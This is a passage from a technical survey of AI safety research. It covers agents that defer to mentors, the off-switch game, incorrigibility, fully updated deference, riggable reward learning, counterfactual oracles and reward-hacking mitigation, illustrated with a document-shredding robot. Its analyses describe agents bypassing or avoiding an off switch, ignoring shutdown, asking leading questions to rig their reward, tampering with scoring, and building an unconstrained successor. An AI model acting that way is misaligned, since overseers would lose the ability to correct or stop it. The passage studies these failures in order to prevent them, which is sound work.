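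Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about old bank statements equally likely. Under the first, they are scrap, and the owner shreds 30% of those she handles. Under the second, she needs them for a court case and never shreds one. The robot samples the first hypothesis and would shred a statement, but the second is still possible, so it hands the statement to her. If she shreds it, the second hypothesis is false and the robot can shred statements from then on. If she keeps nine in a row, the probability of the first hypothesis falls below η, set here at 5%, so the robot discards that hypothesis and files the statements.

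The robot may be wrong to discard the hypothesis, since an owner who shreds 30% of her statements still has a 4% chance of keeping nine in a row. Here the mistake would only fill the drawer, but in another problem the discarded hypothesis might have been the only one that predicted a trap. With N equally likely hypotheses, the chance that the true one ever falls below the threshold η is at most ηN, and Kosoy's regret bound includes a term proportional to ηN. A lower threshold is safer but requires more delegation. At 0.5%, the owner would have to keep 15 statements in a row before the robot discarded the hypothesis.

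Kosoy's guarantee requires a "sane" mentor, who never takes an action that leads into a trap and takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. Copying such a mentor can still give poor results. In a bandit, for example, no action is a trap, so a mentor who chooses at random is sane. The agent therefore uses the mentor to learn which actions are safe and its own planning to choose the best of them.

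If the discount factor is γ, the agent's effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound on its average regret scales as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the bound on the number of delegations as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so a horizon 16 times longer halves the regret bound and doubles the delegation bound. The agent must know γ in advance to set its parameters. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true. With ten times as many hypotheses, both bounds become at least 30 times larger.

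### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption that there are finitely many states. Its agent considers an infinite list of world-models, in which what happens next may depend on the entire history. The agent selects models from most to least probable until the total probability it assigns them exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over those models.

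Suppose the robot has three models of what follows if it shreds some papers, with probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%. On a scale from 0 to 1, shredding is worth 0.9, 0.2 and 0 under the three models. Filing the papers is worth 0.5 under all of them. An agent that maximised its average return would shred them, because shredding is worth 0.61 on average. With β at 0.95, the robot considers only the first two models. The worst value for shredding is then 0.2, so it files the papers.

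An agent this cautious would never discover anything better than filing, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates what following that mentor would be worth in that world. It defers if

X > Y + Z

where X is that value, Y is the agent's own worst-case value and Z is a random positive number. If X is 0.8, Y is 0.5 and Z is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 15%. It also defers whenever Y is zero, which means that every plan it has could end as badly as possible in some plausible world.

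Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety result for any event E that has never happened, such as someone shredding a will. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E.

To see why, imagine a copy of the true world in which all rewards become zero forever once E has happened. Until then, the copy and the true world predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the copy less likely relative to the true world. With β high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a value of zero in it. The agent then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. The designers don't need to describe E or even to have thought of it, as long as it is simple enough for one of the agent's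 world-models to detect.

If w is the initial probability of the true world, and the copy starts out c times as probable as that world, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

With w = 0.1 and c = 0.001, the designers would need a β of 0.999999 to make this 99%. They can improve the figure by letting the mentor act alone for a while before the agent takes over, which raises the probability of the true world.

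Even with this protection, the agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Both actions have precedents, so it can prefer the better one. But the argument about the copied world applies equally to a helpful event that has never happened, so a very pessimistic agent will avoid that too.

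The method also takes an impractical amount of computation unless the set of models is very simple. The safety result covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the results on performance and deferral guarantee only what happens eventually, with no limit on how long it takes.

### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, wanted guarantees that give rates and do not require a belief state. They leave ordinary rewards aside and consider only survival. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor, who shows it the right action for that input. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T steps, so the regret is

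Π μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t)

The agent learns only from the mentor's actions. It never sees the payoffs, because in real life people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The aim is for total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to both approach zero as runs get longer.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks its mentor on a vanishing share of steps has a worst-case regret approaching 1. This means that in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

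Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 of the sections, where it can only guess between two actions. Each wrong guess adds a risk of only 1 in 40,000 on average, but the agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of surviving them all is about 0.001%.

The proof works because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern to learn, so Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The class of rules of the form "shred everything older than a given age" has a VC dimension of 1, because for any single paper one rule shreds it and another keeps it, but no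 rule shreds a newer paper and keeps an older one.

The class only needs a finite VC dimension if no small group of inputs turns up far more often than it would by chance. If an adversary chooses the inputs, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes even the best learner can be forced to make. Learners need the same conditions when mistakes are harmless.

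### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

Learnability limits how many mistakes the agent makes, but one could still be fatal. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume "local generalization", meaning that advice about one input is nearly as good for a similar one:

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here π is the mentor's policy, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs, and L is a constant. If L is 1 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, applying the mentor's advice for one to the other changes the chance of survival by at most one percentage point.

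One of the algorithm's two parts is Hedge, a standard learning method that gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently from the mentor. On each step, the agent picks a policy at random, favoring those with higher weights, and that policy proposes an action. The agent asks the mentor on a small random share of steps so that Hedge has answers to learn from.

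The other part checks the proposed action. The agent considers only earlier inputs that it asked about because they were unfamiliar and on which the mentor took that same action. If the nearest one is too far from the current input, the agent asks again. For example, a robot about to shred a gas bill compares it only with papers it has seen the mentor shred, so it ignores any gas bill the mentor filed.

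Hedge keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If each input has n features, then over T steps the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithms, and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)). With one feature and a million steps, these come to 1% and 10% before constant factors.

The agent's distance threshold depends on the planned length of the run. A longer planned run has a stricter threshold, so its total risk is lower than a shorter run's, even though it has more steps on which something could go wrong. The total risk does not fall during a single run.

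### From survival to reward

A robot that files every paper would never shred a will, but avoiding that mistake isn't enough to make it useful. Plaut and colleagues ended their 2024 paper by asking whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions, in a single attempt. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) answer yes in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, using a chain of three reductions, each showing that an algorithm for an easier problem also solves a harder one.

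The construction starts with a learner that sees the correct action after every step, in a setting where no mistake is fatal. The first reduction lets this learner ask for the correct action on only k of T steps, chosen at random, which multiplies the bound on its mistakes by T/k. The second adds the distance check, so that mistakes happen only on familiar inputs and none of them does much harm.

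The table shows these two bounds for one feature, L = 1, and a policy class with Littlestone dimension 5, assuming the mentor never causes a catastrophe.

| Planned steps | Share of steps with a random question | Distance threshold | Bound on expected mistakes | Bound on chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 10% | 0.01 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 million | 1% | 0.0001 | 500 | 5% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

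The number of mistakes rises, but each becomes so much less dangerous that the total risk falls. The distance check causes extra questions, but in this example their number grows only as the square root of the number of steps. The guarantee is weak for short runs.

The third reduction extends the guarantee from survival to reward without changing the algorithm. The agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the guarantee holds for every payoff function at once. A payoff can be any probability, including the probability that the next state belongs to a chosen group of states, so the agent must be about as likely as the mentor to end up in any given group. Since it visits similar states and takes similar actions, it also earns a similar reward.

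The proof splits the regret into two parts, how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's and how much worse its actions are in the states it reaches. An agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided has a large regret of the first kind at every later step, even if it then acts exactly as the mentor would there. The two parts total at most T + 1 times the regret in the survival problem. That regret shrinks as T grows, so the average loss of reward per step approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces irreversible actions and infinitely many states without being reset.

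### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to agents that hold beliefs about every computable world. The title refers to pay so good that an employee won't risk leaving. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose.

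The agent normally follows the policy that it expects to earn the most. Either of two triggers hands control to a mentor:

- The safety trigger operates when the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. A mentor then takes the next step.
- The random trigger operates at step t with probability t^(−1/3). A mentor chosen at random then acts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, so the agent can learn what the mentors' policies achieve.

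If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. So with L = 999, it hands over control whenever p reaches 0.2%.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent becomes competitive with its best mentor, falling short by more than a small margin on only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The expected number of steps on which the safety trigger operates stays below a fixed bound, however long the agent runs.

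The random trigger also becomes rare, but slowly. At step one million, with γ = 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance of handing over control for about 230 steps, so mentors would still be in charge about 70% of the time. That share falls to about 4% at step one trillion.

The safety theorem and the reasoning behind it resemble Cohen and Hutter's. For any simple event that has never happened, the agent considers some worlds in which the event would bring a reward of −L forever. If L is large enough, the agent's own policy will never cause the event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each additional bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times larger. The limit on safety handovers rises by the same factor.

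Compared with Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one needs no worst-case search over models and can use several mentors. It also has proven rates. But no computer can run it exactly, and it can't tell a harmful novelty from a helpful one. It may also be unable to achieve results that take more skill than any mentor has. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

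### Unfamiliar inputs and valuable answers

To calculate the value of an answer, an agent must predict what the oracle might say. It doesn't need this prediction if it instead asks whenever an input's distance from familiar inputs exceeds a threshold. The difference matters most when the agent's predictions are wrong.

Suppose the robot finds a handwritten sheet. Shredding it earns 1 point if it is scrap and loses 1,000 if it is a will, while filing it earns nothing. The robot puts the chance of a will at 1 in 10,000, so it would shred the sheet if it didn't ask. It calculates that an answer is worth 0.1 points, and asking deducts 0.5, so it doesn't ask. If 1 handwritten sheet in 100 is actually a will, the answer would have been worth 10 points. A robot that asks about every kind of item it hasn't asked about before would ask about its first handwritten sheet, whatever it believed about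 wills.

The distance check also wastes questions. A foreign bus ticket may be as unlike earlier papers as a will is, so the robot would ask about both. Like a KWIK learner, the robot doesn't consider how much an answer matters. It can't, because it never sees the payoffs, which is also why its guarantee holds whatever the payoffs are.

Kosoy's agent and Cohen and Hutter's agent both use beliefs about the mentor. Kosoy's agent has to know which actions the mentor might take, while Cohen and Hutter's agent estimates the value of the mentor's policy. Neither agent weighs the possible answers to a question against the price of asking it. The safety trigger in Golden Handcuffs doesn't use a model of the mentor and depends only on how well the agent expects to do by itself.

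All these agents can manage without a full calculation because the mentor can act for them as well as inform them. When a mentor takes over a dangerous step, the agent is safer immediately, even if it learns nothing, whereas an answer about a reward helps only if the agent later acts on it.

### Mentors who make mistakes

The guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they offer little assurance if the mentor isn't safe. A mentor with a 0.9999 chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, and an agent could match that and have no regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

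A single mistake by the mentor can do more damage in Kosoy's method, because the agent treats any action the mentor might take as safe. If the owner shreds a passport by accident, the robot rejects every hypothesis under which she never shreds passports, and may conclude that it can shred them too. Golden Handcuffs tolerates mistakes better if L is large. With an L about 4,400 times the minimum for a given event, the agent's own policy won't cause the event even if it has already happened 99 times.

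But a mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. Cohen and Hutter contrast their approach with systems in which a person watches the agent and stops bad actions. That person might not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but would be unlikely to carry one out by chance. The owner doesn't need to know every way to start a fire with a shredder, as long as her own way of using it doesn't start one.

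Even a careful mentor may be less safe after taking over from someone else. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the results of earlier actions by the agent and the other mentors, and say researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe in such situations.

### When nobody answers in time

The proofs also assume that the mentor responds before the agent has to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, object that it may be impractical to give every deployed AI system a human supervisor, and that a system may have to behave safely until help arrives. Their model replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, which always earns 0. The agent can instead follow a policy it has already learned, which works well on familiar inputs. Following the policy can earn at most 1 point but may lose any amount.

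An agent that can ask a mentor for help provably has to consider how unfamiliar an input is before it explores. Suppose the reward falls steadily with distance from familiar inputs, and the inputs vary so widely that their average distance is infinite. An agent that follows its learned policy on the first input, however unfamiliar it is, then has infinite expected regret.

Caution doesn't work in every case either. If all the inputs are very unfamiliar, the agent can't safely test its policy on them, so it must either give up the reward it could have earned or risk an enormous loss.

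Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs and abstains wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm. If the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret approaches zero.

The method depends on the agent having a harmless option. A robot that can't reach its owner can leave a paper it is unsure about in the drawer, but a surgical robot may have no safe way to stop halfway through an operation. When the agent abstains, it also doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted, whereas a mentor's answer would have shown it what to do.

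### What counts as similar

The distance check must measure similarity in a way that reflects danger. A current passport and an expired one look almost the same, so a robot that compared papers by appearance might take its owner's decision to shred the expired one as advice to shred the current one.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar case, in which a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, they argue, a good description would place the two spots far apart. The agent only has to measure the distance between a new input and the nearest relevant earlier one, without knowing the description itself.

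This reply makes the assumption easier to accept but doesn't remove the practical difficulty, because the agent still has to measure distance according to the good description. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing the requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. They also can't drop the assumption, because they proved in their 2024 paper that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without it, even for simple classes of policies.

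An agent that describes its inputs in more detail can tell more of them apart, but it has to ask far more questions. In the 2025 paper, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features. Ignoring constant factors, an agent with one feature asks on 10% of steps after 10,000 steps. With ten features, it would need 10^22 steps to reach that rate. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with recorded data, so that it doesn't have to learn about every kind of input by asking.

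## When the agent mispredicts the oracle or can influence its answers

An agent that calculates the value of information relies on its own prediction of the oracle's answer. If it is certain of the answer, it calculates that the question is worth exactly zero, even if its prediction is wrong. It then doesn't ask, so the oracle has no chance to correct it.

A different problem can arise when an agent predicts its oracle well enough to tell how a question's wording will affect the answer. The agent can then choose the wording that produces the answer that would give it the highest score.

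### The off switch as a question

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot considering an action worth U to a human, where the robot doesn't know U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for 0 points, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off, so waiting is a query with two possible answers.

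Suppose the household robot proposes to shred a box of old papers. It believes there is a 70% chance that this is worth 10 points to its owner and a 30% chance that it loses her 20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 point on average. If the robot waits, an owner who knows what the papers are will stop it only when shredding would be a mistake, so waiting is worth 7 points. The robot gains 6 points by leaving the decision to her. For a rational human who knows U, the gain is

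Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The two terms compare waiting with switching off and with acting immediately. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to the value of free information.

The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. When the robot is 99% confident that shredding is worth 10 points, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. Waiting is free in this game, but a query cost of 0.5 would be enough to make this robot act without waiting. At 100% confidence, the robot gains nothing by waiting, even when waiting is free.

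Human error makes confidence more dangerous. If the owner makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 5.7 points to the robot that is 70% sure. For the robot that is 99% sure, it is worth only 8.9, less than the 9.7 from acting at once, so that robot would bypass her. Sometimes this is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

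Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow U. The second is what the robot would lose if the overrides were random. An overconfident robot using this formula would ignore a competent adult, just as the car ignores a toddler.

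Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also requires the human to know U. Suppose the robot has seen that every paper in the box is a duplicate but can't tell its owner this. She may reasonably stop it, so the robot may do better for her by acting without waiting for her decision.

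### When no answer can change the agent's mind

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an agent can be uncertain about what a human wants and still ignore her instructions. In the paper's example, one action earns 2 − 52θ points and the alternative earns 1. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the agent calculates that the first action earns 2 + 52θ.

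The faulty robot expects the first action to earn either 2 or 54 points. Both are more than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. When θ is 1, the action actually loses 50 points. This happens in 5% of runs and lowers the average by 2.5 points. The other runs can't make up for this loss because none earns more than 2 points.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing, so it keeps going.

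Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problems as the sign error. If the household robot gives zero probability to the papers being important, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever its owner says. A very low probability is less serious. A robot that starts at one in a million and believes its owner is right 99% of the time needs three independent objections to reach about even odds.

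He also considers several repairs. If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the 1-point action and switch off any robot that disobeys, which yields 0.9 points on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the places where the switch works if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes a correctly programmed robot shut itself down too. The designers could instead give the robot a shutdown reward equal to what it would have expected to receive by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's total reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases that total.

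Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also rejects the use of a single reward. It proves that no agent maximising one can satisfy all five of the usual criteria for corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) in every environment of a certain class. These environments contain an off switch and an action that permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a higher constant. The paper instead proposes separate rewards ranked by priority, so that the safety rewards rule out actions before the task reward is considered.

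### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a similar objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as a response to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

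Suppose the owner wants one of three tasks done, and the robot considers them equally likely. The right task is worth 10 points if the robot does it and the others are worth nothing, so guessing earns 3.3 on average. If the robot lets her switch it off, she will do the task herself, less well, for 6 points. If these are the only options, the robot should let her switch it off. But if it could stay on and watch her until it knew which task she wanted, it would lose 1 point for watching and earn 9 overall. It should then avoid being switched off, and once it has finished learning, it has no reason to defer to her.

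Making the owner's behaviour uninformative would give the robot less reason to stay on and watch, but it would not solve the problem, because the robot would learn nothing when she reached for the switch.

Defenders of the approach reply that this robot is right. If its prior gives some probability to what the owner really wants and it updates correctly, she is better off with 9 points than with 6. They compare the robot to parents who stay with a toddler even when the toddler, in a tantrum, tells them to go away. On this view, the danger comes from a wrong prior rather than from learning.

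Critics can accept that and still object, because a wrong prior is one of the main reasons for having an off switch. The post imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI could ask about colours and learn from every answer, but no answer would make it reconsider the paperclips.

Another reply is that a real system may be far from having learned everything relevant. In the example, the robot accepts being switched off if finding out on its own what she wants would lower its score by more than 4 points. Uncertainty can therefore make an agent defer for a time that depends on how easily it can learn without her permission.

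### Leading questions

Suppose the owner is equally likely to want task A, worth 10 points, or task B, worth 4, and the wrong task is worth nothing. The robot can ask a neutral question, which she answers truthfully, or a leading question, to which she always answers "A". The robot treats her answer as defining its reward.

| Plan | Score by the learned reward | Average worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|
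| Do A without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Ask a neutral question | 7 | 7 |
| Ask a leading question | 10 | 5 |

A robot that maximises its learned reward will ask the leading question. The answer doesn't help the owner, because the robot does A, as it would have without asking. If the robot instead treated her answer as evidence, and knew that the leading question always produces "A", it would still consider A and B equally likely after hearing it. It would then value the leading question at 5 points and ask the neutral one.

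Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a condition that a learning process must satisfy to prevent this. Let h be everything the agent does and sees from start to finish, and let e(h) be the reward function it ends up with, averaged if it is still unsure. The process is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from every point the agent may reach. The condition compares average reward functions, not scores, so the agent may still earn more by learning. In the example, the neutral question gives an average of half the reward for A and half the reward for B, while the leading question gives only the reward for A. The process is therefore riggable.

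An agent with an unriggable learning process can't make an easier reward function more likely on average, and it never gives up reward that it was certain to get under every reward function it might learn. An agent with a riggable process may give up such reward, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child earns 10 points for becoming a banker if that is the right career, or 1 point for becoming a doctor if that is. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and loses 1 point for asking the mother whichever career is right. The child asks her anyway, becomes a banker and scores 9, although asking the father and then choosing the same career would have scored 1 point more under either reward function.

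### Learning a fact

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. The agent is still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the average reward function doesn't change. But losing deliberately is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

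Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the probability it assigns to each reward function R can be written as

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where μ is a possible environment. Each environment settles which reward functions are correct, or how likely each is, before the agent acts. The agent's experience can only help it find out which environment it is in. If the child's parents always agree, asking either of them reveals the same fact. If their answers are independent coin flips, each parent is equally likely to say "banker", so the process is unriggable. But when they disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career, so the process is influenceable.

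Uninfluenceability rules out the leading question if the fact to be learned is what the owner wants, and the reversed chess reward if the fact is which side the agent plays. It doesn't ensure that the designers have chosen the right fact. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, with enough possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions. The two have the same best policy, so the chess agent's trick can be optimal even under an uninfluenceable process, if the facts that determine the reward are strange enough.

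In a test of the career example on a small grid, money was worth 10 points to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1. One agent accepted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. The other used the mother's answer as the correct reward, whether or not it visited her. The experimenters judged both agents by the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | Behaviour of the first agent | Score by its own learned reward | True score | True score of the second agent |
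|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer doesn't count until the agent hears it. In the second, the agent avoids a question because the answer would leave it with a reward that is hard to earn. I. J. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the answer changes what the agent is scored on as well as what it knows.

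The second agent illustrates a general remedy, which is to define the reward by what would have happened under a fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is not evidence of what the people would have written. This works only if the designers define what counts as asking a parent before they start the agent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to correct it later have to accept some risk of rigging.

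### Scoring episodes at random

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) explains a way to prevent influence over predictions. Here the oracle is the AI system, and people ask it for predictions. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail could cause a bank run that makes the prediction true.

After the system makes its prediction, a random draw determines whether the episode is used for training. If it is, nobody reads the prediction, and a program compares it with a label that people or other systems produced without seeing the prediction. In the remaining episodes, people read the prediction and use it. The system can't tell in advance which episodes will be used for training, so it can't behave well only in those. It also can't improve its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads the predictions it is scored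 on.

This carries over only partly to the household robot. Its owner could roll a die each night to decide whether to rate the evening's work, so that the robot couldn't predict the ratings and tidy properly only on those nights. But she can rate only what she sees, so the robot could still hide papers under the rug. Random scoring also prevents the robot from choosing its questions. If she rates one evening in 20, the robot may have to wait weeks for an answer about a paper that could be a will.

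In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the program computing the score is a physical system that the AI might learn to tamper with. Paul Christiano replied that ordinary training doesn't optimise for such tampering, and that the question is whether training produces a system with the intended goal. Dai then realised that even a system that tried to match the label might do so by changing the label. He concluded that the method needs a system that ignores any influence it has on the label, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

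The design also doesn't guarantee good behaviour when conditions change, because the system may perform badly until it has learned to adjust.

### Checking one source against another

Sometimes the reward signal is faulty. Suppose the robot's reward comes from a sensor that measures how clean the table is but gives a perfect score when covered with a cloth. If that sensor is the robot's only way to learn the value of covering it, more experience will never reveal the mistake.

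In 2017 Tom Everitt and others studied this as the problem of a corrupted reward channel, and recommended richer sources of feedback that let an agent learn about a situation without being in it. For example, the owner could tell the robot from the next room that covering the sensor is bad, or show it how she cleans the table. If at most two of five sources are wrong about a situation, the majority is right.

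The robot needs a limit on how many sources can be wrong at once. If it can ask both the owner and her flatmate leading questions, two matching answers are no better evidence than one.

### Deciding whether to learn from an experience

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, have the agent check each suspicious experience before it learns from it. Their method, MCVL, uses a reward model and learned Q-values. When an observed reward differs from the predicted one by more than a set amount, the agent makes two copies of itself. One trains for a fixed number of steps with the new experience and the other trains without it. The agent then simulates both resulting policies for n steps and scores them with

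Σ γ^t · R̂(s_t, a_t) + γ^n · Q(s_n, a_n)

where the sum runs over those n steps, R̂ is its current reward model and Q its current estimate of the return after them. It accepts the experience if the policy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

Suppose the robot gets an unexpected 10 points after asking a leading question. Training on this experience would teach it to ask leading questions. If it currently estimates that asking leading questions would earn 5 points and asking neutral ones would earn 7, it discards the experience. When its estimates are within ε of the true returns, the method always rejects an experience that would reduce the true return by more than 2ε. If asking leading questions reduces the true return by 2 points, the robot is certain to discard the experience when ε is 0.5, but might train on it when ε is 1.5.

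In one test, an agent earned 1 point for moving a box up and lost 1 for moving it down, but could also collect 5 points from a faulty cell at the bottom. An ordinary Q-learning agent pursued the 5 points and moved the box down. The agent with MCVL rejected the experiences that led to this behaviour. When the 5 points were at the top instead, where collecting them didn't interfere with the task, the MCVL agent accepted them. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, the MCVL agent's final performance was close to that of an agent trained on the true reward.

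The two-copy comparison depends on initial training data without exploitable errors. In the box task, MCVL without such data did no better than ordinary Q-learning, while 300 steps of initial training were enough in every run. Keeping the initial reward model fixed also matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so the comparison mattered mainly in the other two. In a task where a bucket made all tomatoes look watered, MCVL worked only because the experimenters gave the agent a simulation that the bucket didn't distort. MCVL also made training on the simulated robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

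MCVL judges new experience by the agent's current values, so it can preserve wrong values as well as good ones. Suppose the robot is mistakenly sure that its owner wants A, and she gives it a high reward for B. A policy that learned from this reward would do B more often and score worse by the robot's current estimates, so the robot could reject a genuine correction. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimator can entrench bad preferences.

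### Oracles with aims of their own

An oracle may also have reasons to influence the agent. Yan and Zhang (2024), in *The Human-AI Substitution Game*, consider workers who label data for a model that will replace them. They are paid for each label, so they benefit if the model learns slowly. In the formal game, a labeler can't lie but can decline to answer, and receives nothing unless the learner can eventually identify the correct rule.

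Yan and Zhang prove that an expert who declines some questions can exponentially increase the number of answers a learner needs. Suppose the expert knows which one of 1,024 machine parts is faulty. The learner could find it with ten yes-or-no questions, each about half of the remaining parts. If the expert answers only questions about single parts, the learner may need 1,023 answers.

But a refusal can also reveal information. In one of their examples, there are five possible rules for labeling three items:

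| Rule | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | + |
| 2 | − | − | + |
| 3 | + | + | − |
| 4 | − | + | − |
| 5 | + | + | + |

If the labeler declines to label item 1, the learner can no longer tell rule 1 from rule 2, or rule 3 from rule 4. A labeler who wants to be paid must leave the correct rule identifiable, so the learner can infer that the correct rule is rule 5 without paying for any labels.

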